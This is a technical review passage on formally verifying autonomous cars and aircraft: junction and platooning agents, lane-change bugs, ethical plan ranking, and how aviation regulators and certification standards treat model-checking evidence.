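Alves, Dennis and Fisher began with rule 170 alone. Their paper *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle* (2020) describes how to turn a rule's formula into plans for a BDI agent. Each action in the formula gives the agent a new belief, which becomes the guard on the next plan. For example, an agent that has looked and seen nobody can then check for a gap.

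For the 2021 study, the researchers first modelled the junction as a set of five timed automata. One represents the car, one represents the junction, and the others represent the traffic sign, the road users and the gaps in traffic. The researchers checked these with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. They then used the automata as a design for a Gwendolen agent, which they checked with AJPF.

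The agent's world is a grid of nine squares. The car starts in one corner, moves up to the junction and reads the sign, which the Java environment picks at random. If it sees someone crossing, it waits and looks again. If the way is clear, it checks for a safe gap and enters the junction once it finds one. Java code also sets at random whether anyone is crossing and whether there is a gap. AJPF explores all these choices.

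| | UPPAAL | AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Five automata drawn by hand | The agent program |
| Time | Clocks with upper and lower limits | Only the order of events |
| Road users | Up to three | Three, one of them in the car's way |
| Properties | 18 | 12 |
| Longest check | 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Most memory used | About 49 MB | 899 MB |
| Violations | None | None |

AJPF explored the same 703 states for every property, because the program and its environment stayed the same. Checking each property took far less than the two hours needed for one property of the Executive, since the junction agent has one short job to do. The researchers kept the grid small to limit the number of states.

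UPPAAL can check a design before anyone has written the program, and it can check deadlines, whereas AJPF checks the program itself. The agent has separate goals for junctions with stop signs and those with give-way signs, so AJPF's printout shows which rule the agent was following. Alves and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, investigators could use such a record to decide whether the agent or the digital version of the rules needs to change.

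### What the thirty properties cover

All thirty properties passed, but the total overstates how much the researchers proved. Nine of the UPPAAL properties are three properties, each repeated for one, two and three road users. Four others concern time limits that the modellers had written into the automaton, such as the property that the car's clock reads between 0 and 3 while it looks for road users. Alves and colleagues conclude that the limits are reasonable and could become recommendations for a Digital Highway Code, but the proofs show only that the automaton keeps to them. If the modellers had allowed 30 units for looking and changed the property to match, it could also have passed.

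The most useful property checked in UPPAAL is that the car has not entered the junction while anyone is crossing, which is close to what a pedestrian would want to know. UPPAAL would have reported a violation if a modelled pedestrian could step out just after the car had entered. The property passed, so no pedestrian in the model does this, although people on real roads do.

The best AJPF property is the matching one for the program, that the agent enters only if it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. Two others add very little. They are supposed to show that the agent applies the right rules, and the one for stop signs has this form:

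```
( B sign ∧ B stopped ) ⇒ □ goal( enter_under_rules_170_and_171 )
```

Without an "always" at the front, the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. The agent hasn't reached the junction by then and doesn't believe it has stopped, so the formula is true whatever the agent does later, even if it ignores the stop sign.

None of the twelve AJPF properties requires the car to have stopped before it enters, as rule 171 demands. Adding one would not help much, because of how the program handles the belief. In simplified notation, the plan for a stop sign is:

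```
+stop_sign : { B sign } <- +stopped, +!enter_junction
```

When the agent sees the sign, it immediately records that it has stopped, without braking or waiting for a report that the wheels have stopped turning. The plan for a give-way sign records that the car has both stopped and given way before it has looked for traffic. The 2011 head-on formula for aircraft had a similar weakness. A better agent would pass the order to stop to the control system and add the belief that the car had stopped only when a speed sensor confirmed it.

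Alves and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is simple. It has no driving behaviour, so they did not check speed or trajectory. They also left out collision avoidance and interaction between several automated cars. The two levels of checking are independent, which they present as a trade-off. Developers can reuse the UPPAAL design with another programming language, but nobody has proved that the program matches the design.

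The UPPAAL design and the printed agent program differ in what the car does when it finds no safe gap. In the design, the car goes back to waiting and then looks for road users again. In the program, it only rechecks the gap and relies on its earlier belief that nobody is crossing, so it drives in as soon as a gap appears. At a busy junction, that belief could be a minute old. The program still satisfies the property about road users, because the property concerns what the agent believes and the Java environment never sends anyone into the road during the wait. Checking the design in UPPAAL couldn't have revealed the problem either, because in the design the car looks again.

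### Linking the levels: vehicle platoons

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) had already combined UPPAAL and AJPF in a way that makes such a mismatch easier to find. A platoon is a line of vehicles that travel close together, with a professional driver leading and the others following automatically. A platoon's rules come from its designers rather than the Highway Code, but the same method would work for road rules.

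To join the middle of a platoon, a vehicle sends a request to the lead vehicle, which signals the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a space of about 17 metres. Once the space is open, the lead vehicle sends permission to join, and the driver of the new vehicle changes lane manually. The new vehicle's automatic speed control then takes over, and its automatic steering also switches on when it is within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead. Finally, the lead vehicle signals the platoon to close its gaps to about 5 metres.

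Some of the requirements concern decisions, such as never starting to change lane without the leader's agreement. Others concern timing. AJPF can't check timing, and it is too slow for a whole platoon. UPPAAL is fast and has clocks, but can't run the agent program. Kamali and colleagues therefore checked each kind of requirement with the tool that suits it, and proved a theorem that joins the results. For two vehicles, it has this form:

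```
V1' ‖ A1  ‖ C'               satisfies  φa
V2' ‖ A2  ‖ C'               satisfies  φa
V1  ‖ A1' ‖ C ‖ A2' ‖ V2     satisfies  φt
------------------------------------------------
V1  ‖ A1  ‖ C ‖ A2  ‖ V2     satisfies  φa and φt
```

V is a vehicle, A is its agent program, C is the radio link, and ‖ means "running together with". The properties φa and φt concern the agents' decisions and timing, respectively. A prime mark (') indicates a simplified version. V' and C' have no deadlines, so "the message arrives within three seconds" becomes "the message eventually arrives". They allow everything the real vehicle and radio can do and more, so a decision rule that holds with the simplified versions also holds with the real ones. A' is an automaton that sends and receives the same messages as the agent program but leaves out its beliefs and reasoning.

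The theorem has two important conditions. First, no property may mix beliefs with deadlines, so the method cannot prove that a car will believe within five seconds that the space is open. That would rule out many useful road rules, such as a limit on how old a belief about pedestrians may be. Second, A' must behave exactly like the agent program as seen from outside.

Kamali and colleagues built A' by hand, which could have introduced errors. To check it, they wrote formulas that describe how the automaton behaves, ignoring time, and used AJPF to verify that the agent program satisfies them. The junction study has a table that matches each part of the design to a part of the program but doesn't report a check like this. A formula requiring the agent to look for road users again after failing to find a gap would probably have exposed the difference between the design and the program.

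AJPF took around 12 hours to check the agent, while UPPAAL checked a leader and three followers in less than 3 seconds. Among other things, UPPAAL confirmed that a vehicle takes between 50 and 90 seconds to join and between 30 and 50 to leave. The paper also gives engineers' estimates that a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds, and that adjusting the space or closing up takes 5 to 15. Added together as the paper describes, these estimates give 30 to 70 seconds for joining and 20 to 40 for leaving. The model that UPPAAL checked must differ from the paper's description, so a certifier would have to ask for the model itself.

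The program that AJPF checked also controls vehicles in a racing simulator and small outdoor robots, so this is stronger evidence about real software than the junction study. But the researchers had to leave out two procedures for handling radio delays, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. One keeps the platoon safe during a delay it can recover from, and the other breaks up the platoon if it can't recover. A platoon depends on its radio, so these procedures are among those that most need checking.

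*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) takes up the idea of splitting the problem and adds space as a third part. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) cites the platoon study as an example of how to obtain safety guarantees at the design stage.

### The car that signalled right and moved left

Researchers designed all the agents described so far to be checked. In *Application of formal verification to the lane change module of an autonomous vehicle*, Zita and colleagues (2017) instead checked software that a company was developing for real cars. They modelled it by hand as a state machine with variables and checked the model with a tool called Supremica, which found several bugs. They then confirmed that the bugs were in the actual code by writing tests that triggered the same behaviour. For some of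 the bugs, they also showed that a correction removed the error.

*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) describes bugs in a module from Zenuity, a Swedish developer of self-driving software. The module tracks the stages of a lane change, and sits between a planner that requests the change and another that works out the path. Because of one bug, the car could, under certain circumstances, signal right, check for traffic on the right, and then move left once the right-hand lane was clear.

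Selvaraj and colleagues tried three ways of checking one requirement, that a car must always change lanes to the side it has signalled. The module was written in MATLAB, which none of their tools could read, so they had to translate it for each one.

| Tool | What the researchers wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supremica | A state machine with 76 locations, 144 transitions and 20 variables | Violation, with a counterexample of 43 events |
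| TLC, a model checker for the language TLA+ | A translation of 250 lines with 20 variables | Violation, with a counterexample of 5 steps |
| SPARK, a version of Ada with proof tools | A new version of the module, with conditions attached to its procedures | Inconclusive |

The Supremica model combined with the requirement had 1,522,117 reachable states, and Supremica found the violation in less than a second. AJPF, which runs the actual program, took several seconds to check the junction agent's 703 states. The TLA+ and Supremica counterexamples probably differ in length because one TLA+ step covers a whole function, which the Supremica model splits into smaller events.

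SPARK could not prove the requirement, but the code was not necessarily wrong. The tools might have needed more conditions on the individual procedures. The researchers had written the code first and added the conditions afterwards, and they recommend writing the conditions first. SPARK is better at finding faults such as division by zero, which would be difficult to include in the other two models.

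Selvaraj and colleagues spent most of their effort on modelling. They found learning the tools easier than deciding how much detail to include and how to state the requirement. They valued the counterexamples most, because developers can act on them. The biggest obstacle to using the method at a company was that the model is separate from the software, so someone has to update the model by hand whenever the code changes.

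In *Modeling and Synthesis of the Lane Change Function of an Autonomous Vehicle*, Krook, Zita and colleagues tried to correct the logic automatically with a tool that generates extra restrictions to prevent a module from breaking its requirements. Some of the restrictions limited how the module's input could change. The lane-change module can't control its input, so these restrictions were in effect new requirements for the software that supplies it.

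### Checking the planner as it changes

König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, removed most of the manual translation. They worked on a planner that decides when a car on a motorway should accelerate, brake and change lane, which Bosch and Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software company, were jointly developing. Its developers changed the C++ code frequently, so the researchers built a tool that turns each new version into a model for the checker nuXmv. Engineers add comments to the code to link its variables to those of the simulated motorway. This is mostly a one-off job, unless a new version of the planner needs information that the simulated motorway doesn't provide.

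The motorway has three lanes and an adjustable number of other cars. At each one-second step, every other car can choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 metres per second squared. It can also start a lane change or abandon one halfway through. The researchers excluded only extreme behaviour, so that the planner's car could always avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking immediately. A crash therefore means that the planner made a mistake. In their published files, *Artifact for "Towards Safe Autonomous Driving"* (2024), the property to check is named "no blamable crash".

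The method found two safety-relevant bugs in development versions of the planner. When nuXmv finds a crash, the tool turns it into a scenario that developers can replay in a simulator, which also guards against errors in the model. Because the company's code is confidential, the researchers published a simpler planner with the same two bugs. They then fixed the bugs and used nuXmv to prove that the repaired planner was safe in the simulated motorway.

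This is probably the most practical of the road studies. Unlike the Liverpool approach, it checks ordinary C++ rather than a BDI program, uses positions and speeds rather than beliefs, and looks for crashes rather than broken rules. The researchers say their main purpose for now is to cover more dangerous situations than test drives and simulations do, rather than to prove that the planner is correct. They assume perfect sensors and control of the car. The tool can't yet trace a crash to the lines of code responsible, whereas AJPF can show the beliefs and goals behind each decision.

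Some other projects check each manoeuvre instead of the whole program. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) turns a planner's possible manoeuvres into sequences of simple descriptions of the traffic scene, which a monitor compares with traffic rules in LTL. Irani Liu and Althoff (2023) put model checking inside the planner. Their method calculates where the car could go and keeps only the "driving corridors" that comply with its formal rules. The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, because the rules apply to its output. But the calculation has to finish while the car is moving, and this approach can't show before delivery that the car will always find a legal way forward.

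Developers can also test a planner without building a model of it. *SafePlanner* (2026) generates traffic scenes and varies how the other vehicles behave, steering the search towards situations likely to expose a fault. It checks whether the car crashes, gets stuck or fails to complete its journey. These checks would catch an overcautious car that waits at a junction for ever, but not one that drives through a stop sign without hitting anything. Developers could add a corrected formula for rule 171 as a fourth check, using the car's speed in the simulator to tell whether it had stopped.

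## Agents that may break a rule to stay safe

Most properties in these studies treat any departure from a written rule as a fault. A competent pilot would sometimes fail such a check, because aviation law lets pilots break a rule to prevent an accident.

The European Union's rules of the air (EUR-Lex, 2023) let a pilot depart from them when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". A separate clause keeps the pilot responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert collision", and the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* has the same wording for Britain. Article 249 of Britain's Air Navigation Order 2016 (*Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties*) allows a departure "to the extent necessary" for "avoiding immediate danger", but the pilot must report it in writing within ten days.

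The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets American pilots "deviate from any rule of this part" in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives remote pilots of small drones the same power. The American regulator at first planned to withhold this power from them. It reasoned that a small drone is so easy to land that its operator shouldn't need to break a rule, according to a quotation in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency*.

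The Highway Code has no general clause like these, but some of its rules contain their own exceptions. For example, drivers must not stop on a motorway except in an emergency. English courts also accept a narrow defence, duress of circumstances, from a driver who broke the law to avoid death or serious injury. However, this defence gives a programmer little guidance on what to put in a plan's guard.

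In an emergency, the Rules of the Road Advisor suspends more rules than aviation law does. Collenette and colleagues read the Code as meaning that most of its rules don't apply in an emergency, so their program drops all the standard rules when a car reports one. A car swerving around a child may need to cross a white line, but it has no reason to stop giving way to pedestrians. Adding aviation law's phrase "to the extent necessary" would keep in force the rules that the car doesn't need to break.

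### Turning left on purpose

The basic 2011 aircraft agent always turned right when another aircraft approached head-on. Webster and colleagues then wrote a version that could turn left if the oncoming pilot started to roll left, which an observer can see because the left wing drops. That pilot's left is the agent's right, so if the agent follows the rule to turn right, both aircraft go to the same side.

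In the new version, the sensor unit reports which way the other aircraft seems to intend to turn. The agent turns left if the answer is left, and otherwise turns right. This agent would fail the original property, so the researchers replaced that property with three, one for each possible report. They print the one for an intended right turn, which in shortened notation is:

```
□( B approaching ∧ B intention(right) ⇒ B direction(right) )
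```

The agent satisfied all three properties, along with the unchanged ones for left turns near an aerodrome and clearance to taxi. But the proof now shows that the agent follows the researchers' version of the head-on rule rather than the original, so someone has to justify the change.

Unlike the written rule, the new rule depends on guessing what the other pilot will do. That guess can be wrong if, for instance, a gust tips the other aircraft's wing.

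| Agent's belief about the other aircraft | What the other aircraft does | Agent's turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will turn right, or unknown | Turns right | Right | They move apart |
| Will turn right, or unknown | Turns left | Right | Both go to the same side |
| Will turn left | Turns left | Left | They move apart |
| Will turn left | Turns right | Left | Both go to the same side |

The basic agent is in danger only when the other pilot turns the wrong way. The new agent avoids danger in many of those cases but faces a new one, shown in the last row, when the other pilot obeys the rule and the agent breaks it.

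Whether the change makes flying safer depends on numbers that the proof doesn't include. As an invented example, suppose that one oncoming pilot in 100 turns left, and that the sensor recognises 90% of those turns but wrongly reports a left turn for 2% of the pilots who turn right. The basic agent would go to the same side as the other aircraft in 1% of encounters. The new agent would do so in about 2.1%, made up of 0.1% from missed left turns and 2% from false reports. It would improve on the basic agent only if the sensor's false-report rate were below about 0.9%. A manufacturer would need real figures to defend the new rule.

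Webster and colleagues reply by appealing to airmanship. They argue that all the Rules of the Air are subject to interpretation and that a good pilot would also turn left in this situation, so there is no conflict in practice. The law gives them some support, since pilots may depart from a rule to avoid danger. Article 249 also comes close to imposing a legal duty of airmanship, because following the rules doesn't excuse a person who neglects precautions "required by ordinary aviation practice".

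The reply justifies a left turn in the case they describe, but their agent turns left more often than that. It does so whenever it believes the other aircraft intends to, even if the aircraft are still far enough apart for a right turn to be safe. The legal permission covers only departures that are necessary. A property closer to the law would be:

```
□( B approaching ∧ ¬B right_turn_dangerous ⇒ B direction(right) )
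```

Someone would still have to define "dangerous", preferably with help from pilots. Webster and colleagues accept that the properties need to be validated against the required standards of behaviour. They later interviewed experts for the Executive, and similar interviews could have tested the left turn.

### Choosing the least bad plan

The left-turn agent has a plan for one exception that its programmers foresaw. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that must choose among plans when some or all are bad. They give the agent an ethical policy and verify that it picks the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

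In an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and the same two colleagues described a prototype that extends Gwendolen into a language called Ethan. They assume that an Ethan agent's ordinary plans are ethical and have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. The agent uses its ethical policy only if it has no suitable plan or its plans have failed. Slides from AI4Industry (2023) call this "Ethical Reasoning as a Fall Back".

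When the agent runs out of plans, it sends a separate planner its goal and a list of ethical concerns that matter in the current phase of flight, such as not hitting people. The planner returns several plans and labels each with the concerns it might violate. The agent then chooses a plan using its ranking of the concerns, which it does not share with the planner. If the chosen plan fails, the agent discards it and picks the best of the rest.

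Each concern has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank. If two plans' worst violations have the same rank, it prefers the plan with fewer violations of that rank. If the plans are still tied, it compares them at the next rank down.

Take an imaginary aircraft that is running out of fuel and has three ranked rules:

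- Rank 3: do not endanger people.
- Rank 2: do not damage property.
- Rank 1: do not fly low near buildings.

Plan A is to land on an empty road beside some houses, which would destroy a fence. Plan B is to land in a field with a walker in it. Plan A violates rules at ranks 2 and 1, and plan B violates only a rule at rank 3. The agent chooses plan A because its worst violation is less serious, even though it breaks more rules. If a cyclist appears on the road, plan A violates rules at all three ranks. The plans are then equal at rank 3, so the agent compares them at rank 2 and chooses plan B because it damages no property.

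The agent doesn't consider how likely or severe a violation is. Plan B carries the same label whether the walker is at the far end of the field, with almost no chance of injury, or directly in the aircraft's path. Whoever writes the labels therefore has to decide which risks are small enough to leave out.

Dennis and colleagues tried the method on three emergencies they developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The numbers in brackets are the ranks each plan violates.

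| Emergency | Available plans | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail while lining up for take-off | Left, towards runway lights (1, 2); right, towards a member of staff (1, 3); straight on, towards a manned aircraft (4) | Left |
| An intruder keeps approaching after the agent has turned right | Turn left (2); make an emergency landing (2, 3, 4); return to base (4) | Turn left, then return to base |
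| Low fuel and no safe landing site | Field with power lines (1, 2, 3, 4); field with people (2, 5); empty public road (2, 4) | Road |

Every plan in the table violates something. The researchers contrast their method with an "ethical governor" that Arkin and colleagues designed for military aircraft, which forbids any plan it judges unethical. In the first emergency, a governor that forbade all violations would leave the agent with no plan, and the aircraft would keep rolling towards the manned one.

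In the second emergency, this agent also turns left, but only after turning right, as the rule requires, and waiting to see whether that works. Its left turn is therefore easier to defend as a necessary departure from the rule than that of the 2011 version, which turns left based on a prediction. The disadvantage is that the aircraft may still be closing on each other while the agent waits.

### What the ethical proof covers

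The researchers used AJPF to check the intruder emergency, letting the intruder appear or disappear at any point so that each plan could succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each concern. In simplified notation, the one for the most serious concern is:

```
□( B concern(hit_aircraft) ⇒ B others_violate([hit_aircraft]) )
```

It means that if the chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, so does every plan the agent hasn't yet tried. The other three properties have the same form, with longer lists of concerns that are at least as serious. AJPF explored 54 states for each property and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

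These four properties don't establish that the agent always makes the best choice. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing instead of returning to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the landing also endangers objects on the ground and breaks the low-flying rule, so it is the wrong choice. All four properties would still hold, because returning to base also carries the most serious label. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

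They call the work preliminary and leave open how well it scales. To express the properties, they had to add beliefs and rules to the agent that serve only the verification. They consider this undesirable because such additions could change how the program runs.

The biggest assumption is that the labels are right. The researchers didn't build a general planner, so they wrote the plans and labels for each emergency by hand. Labelling plans correctly may well be harder than choosing between them. In a real aircraft, the planner would have to predict whether a landing site has people on it. If it missed them, the agent could choose that site without violating any of the proved properties.

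The method also assumes that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, their rankings may not combine into a single ranking. For example, if one context ranks concern B above concern A and the other ranks C above A, the agent has no way to compare B with C.

### Rulebooks for cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, allows for such gaps. It defines a rulebook as a set of rules with priorities, some of which may have no fixed order between them. Each possible outcome gets a score under each rule for how badly it breaks that rule, so a car can distinguish between drifting slightly over a lane marking and driving down the wrong side of the road. An Ethan agent would treat both as the same violation.

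If the top rule's score measures the risk to people and the priorities are strict, the smallest reduction in that risk outweighs any benefit lower down, so a car would score best by staying parked. Engineers therefore have to set a level of risk below which the score is zero. The person labelling an aircraft's plans has to make the same decision, but in a rulebook it is a number that others can question.

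Later work uses such rankings while the car is moving. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that tries to satisfy all its rules and, if it can't, relaxes them one by one, starting with the least important, until it can satisfy the rest. This gives a car something like the pilot's permission to depart from the rules.

### Who chooses the ranking

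A model checker can prove that an agent follows its ranking, but no proof can show that the ranking is right. The 2013 aircraft paper's general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to other property, but in its brake-failure emergency, damage to the airport's lights is worse than damage to the aircraft. Both rankings are defensible, since a broken runway light could endanger the next flight.

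Asking the people affected may not settle how to rank the rules either. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that collecting stakeholders' values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. Helou and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, asked people to compare ways of driving through the same traffic scene and used the answers to test a rulebook. Their method can show whether a ranking matches common opinion, which would help a manufacturer defend it. But common opinion can still be wrong about how much danger one group of road users should accept for the convenience of another.

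The main reply is that an explicit ranking can be inspected. People outside the program choose and rank the concerns that the Ethan agent uses to choose its actions. A regulator can read the list, object to one line and have it changed, which is much harder to do with a human pilot's instincts.

A mistake in the 2013 paper shows how useful such an inspection can be. In the text, damaging the aircraft has rank 1 and hitting a manned aircraft has rank 4, but the program printed for the brake-failure emergency reverses these numbers. If the agent used the reversed numbers with the selection rule in the text, it would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft. The researchers report that it turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version. AJPF would not detect such a mistake if the property took its ranking from the same faulty list, but a pilot reading those four lines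 could spot it at once.

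## How aviation regulators have treated this evidence

Webster and colleagues (2014) suggest that a manufacturer could show the model checker's output and the simulation results to the CAA or its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) wrote in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* that the use of model checking on practical autonomous systems was still at a very early stage. Neither paper reports that a regulator approved an aircraft because someone had checked its agent program.

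Industry had closer ties to the research than regulators did. BAE Systems and Airbus's British company were partners in the Virtual Engineering Centre, the Liverpool initiative that supported the work. Webster and colleagues name no regulator among the partners and funders they thank.

### What regulators asked for at the time

The studies responded to CAP 722, the CAA's guidance on unmanned aircraft. The 2010 edition required an unmanned aircraft to be no less safe than a manned one, to behave equivalently, and to be "transparent", meaning that other airspace users and existing services such as air traffic control should not have to treat it specially.

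Proofs about the Rules of the Air mostly help to show equivalent behaviour. An unmanned aircraft that gives way correctly and waits for clearance acts, in those respects, as a piloted one would. Whether it is no less safe depends partly on accident rates, which a proof about an agent's beliefs can't establish. The proofs don't settle transparency either, because they show that the Executive will always check the radio again but not how soon, and a controller used to an answer within seconds would notice a slow one.

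The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, was stricter. In 2011 it called a remote pilot "essential" for any unmanned aircraft flying near other civil aircraft. According to Patchett and colleagues, ICAO didn't expect fully autonomous operation in the foreseeable future, and it gave remote pilots the same responsibilities as pilots on board.

The Executive flies between airports with no pilot in the program, so it seems to be what ICAO had ruled out. Webster and colleagues reply that a person still sets its goals and can take over at any time. They add that any remotely piloted aircraft becomes autonomous, even if only briefly, when it loses its radio link, so the software that flies it then will need certification like other equipment on board.

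Their strongest argument is about lost links, but it supports a much smaller program than the Executive. A manufacturer might use a short fixed procedure in which the aircraft follows its current flight plan for a few seconds and then returns to base. That program would still have to avoid other traffic, but it would not need most of the 23 properties.

Manufacturers wanted settled rules before they invested in an autonomous aircraft, but regulators wanted an aircraft to examine before they wrote the rules. Webster and colleagues hoped that a detailed virtual prototype would give regulators something to examine for much less than the cost of building a real aircraft.

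### How a proof can count

Aircraft certification starts with what can fail. Under paragraph 1309 of the European specifications, the worse a failure's consequences, the rarer it must be. The strictest of the four limits is one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Patchett and colleagues give the others as one minor failure in 1,000 hours, one major failure in 100,000 and one hazardous failure in 10 million.

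Engineers assess a design by asking whether each function could happen when it shouldn't, fail to happen when it should, or happen incorrectly. Patchett and colleagues point out that this analysis reveals little about a pilot's decisions. The Liverpool properties could fill some of that gap. An aircraft performs a function when it shouldn't if it taxis without clearance, fails to perform one when it should if it ignores an intruder, and performs one incorrectly if it turns left instead of right.

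No manufacturer can demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. A programming mistake also takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, rather than developing through wear as a fault in a pump does. Regulators therefore look at how carefully developers wrote and checked the software.

The main guide is DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that manufacturers use in North America and Europe. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that doesn't affect safety. At level A, developers have to trace every requirement down to the code, test the code against the requirements, and measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercised.

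A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus had already replaced unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, with proofs for some A380 software. Under the supplement, the notation must have an exact meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. Developers must also state and justify their assumptions and still run tests on the type of computer used on the aircraft.

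The table applies this approach to the Executive.

| What a regulator would want to know | Could a proof help? | What the Executive studies offer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the requirements right and consistent? | Partly | Expert interviews and 23 formulas, some stricter or weaker than the rule |
| Does the program meet them? | Yes | AJPF proofs, under stated assumptions |
| Does the program do anything nobody asked for? | Only if the requirements are complete | Little, because 23 formulas don't describe the whole program |
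| Does it work on the aircraft's own computer? | No, this needs tests | Flights in a simulator |

A manufacturer could therefore use the AJPF proofs to replace some tests, but not to justify skipping the measurement of how much of the code the tests exercise. The Executive also needs the Gwendolen interpreter and a Java virtual machine to run. The proof covers the interpreter's behaviour only on the model checker's special virtual machine, so the virtual machine on the aircraft would need its own evidence.

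### Why AJPF would need qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a development or checking tool is reliable enough for the work that depends on it. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that AJPF would need rigorous qualification before the FAA or the CAA could accept its results.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explained when tools that use AI need qualification. A tool needs to be qualified, to a level that matches the risk, when people rely on its output without fully and independently verifying it. With that check, it may not need qualification. The same reasoning applies to a model checker.

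When AJPF reports a violation, a manufacturer's engineers don't have to trust the tool, because they can follow the run and confirm the mistake, as the researchers did with the Executive's fuel reading. But when it reports that a property holds, there is no run to follow, so they have to trust that its search was complete. If AJPF wrongly treated two different states as the same, it would stop exploring too early and could report that a property holds without having proved it.

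To qualify AJPF, a manufacturer would have to write down exactly what the tool should do, test it against that description and control every version. This is a lot of work for a research tool with few users. The guidance is also due to change. EUROCAE, the European body that writes industry standards for aviation equipment, expects a revised document on tool qualification in 2029 (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

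The second model checker, SPIN, gave matching verdicts in 2011, but these don't independently confirm AJPF's because they concerned a separate description of a simpler agent. The later extension that turns the agent program into a SPIN model comes closer to an independent check, but any fault in the steps that AJPF performs before the conversion would affect both results. Until someone qualifies AJPF, its most practical use is to find bugs, while conventional tests supply the formal evidence.

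### Three proposals from researchers

Patchett and colleagues wanted to find certification problems before anyone built the aircraft, through a process they call virtual certification. Engineers would first prove properties of the decision-making software, then run it with a simple aircraft model in very many situations. They would use more detailed models near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and show regulators the most important cases in real time.

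They think testing an autonomous aircraft has one advantage over ordinary flight testing, because engineers can test the same decision-maker that will later fly. A test pilot is highly trained and may not decide as an ordinary pilot would on a routine flight.

Even so, they doubted that anyone would ever certify an unmanned aircraft on virtual evidence. They valued the process mainly because it would show flight testers where the risks were. ASTRAEA, a British programme for opening ordinary airspace to unmanned aircraft, was developing such a process, starting from the certification code for light aircraft. It planned to produce hazard analyses, compliance checklists and a list of extra conditions for matters such as the control link and the level of autonomy.

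#### An aircraft that watches its own limits

Certification applies to an aircraft as it was when the regulator examined it, but parts wear out and surroundings change. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the system monitor whether it is still within the limits under which the regulator certified it. If the aircraft detects that its approval may no longer apply, it tries to stop the problem from getting worse. "Self-certification" is a confusing name for this, because the aircraft doesn't approve itself and regulators already use the term for a manufacturer's declaration that its own product complies.

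The agent would consult four models: one of the safety limits, one of the aircraft's own parts, one of its tasks and one of how it should communicate with people. In the paper's example, an unmanned aircraft must always send its flight status to the ground within the next second, and its model of itself defines a working antenna:

```
□ ◇≤1 send(flight_status, user)
working(antenna)  ⇔  send ∧ receive
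```

When the antenna is damaged, the agent registers that the antenna isn't working. A runtime monitor infers that the aircraft can't transmit and therefore can't meet the requirement, and it warns the agent. The agent can then look for another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing.

The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. An antenna that isn't working has lost the ability to send, receive, or both. If it can still send, the aircraft meets the requirement and the warning is false. The researchers have the agent check for this possibility before it acts, but describing sending and receiving separately would be simpler. A regulator would have to review the aircraft's model of itself as carefully as the agent's plans, since both affect the decision about when to land.

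The first monitors would also be written by hand, because the researchers expect automatic extraction from long, informal safety documents to be extremely complex. The researchers do not settle what would count as a certified autonomous system.

#### A licence exam for software

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer contains fast responses, like those of an autopilot. The rules layer follows written rules such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer takes over in unexpected situations where following the rules may be wrong, and applies principles such as airmanship. An Ethan agent's ordinary plans belong in the rules layer and its ranked concerns in the principles layer, so a regulator could assess them separately.

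Regulators would also have more to do under the framework. Existing standards are generally written for a known, fixed set of hazards and a competent human operator. For software, regulators would have to say which rules apply, what overall result they expect and what must never happen, including things too obvious to tell a person. They would also have to say how much work the system should get through. Otherwise, an automated air traffic controller could keep aircraft apart by grounding all of them, just as an aircraft could obey the taxi rule by never leaving the ramp.

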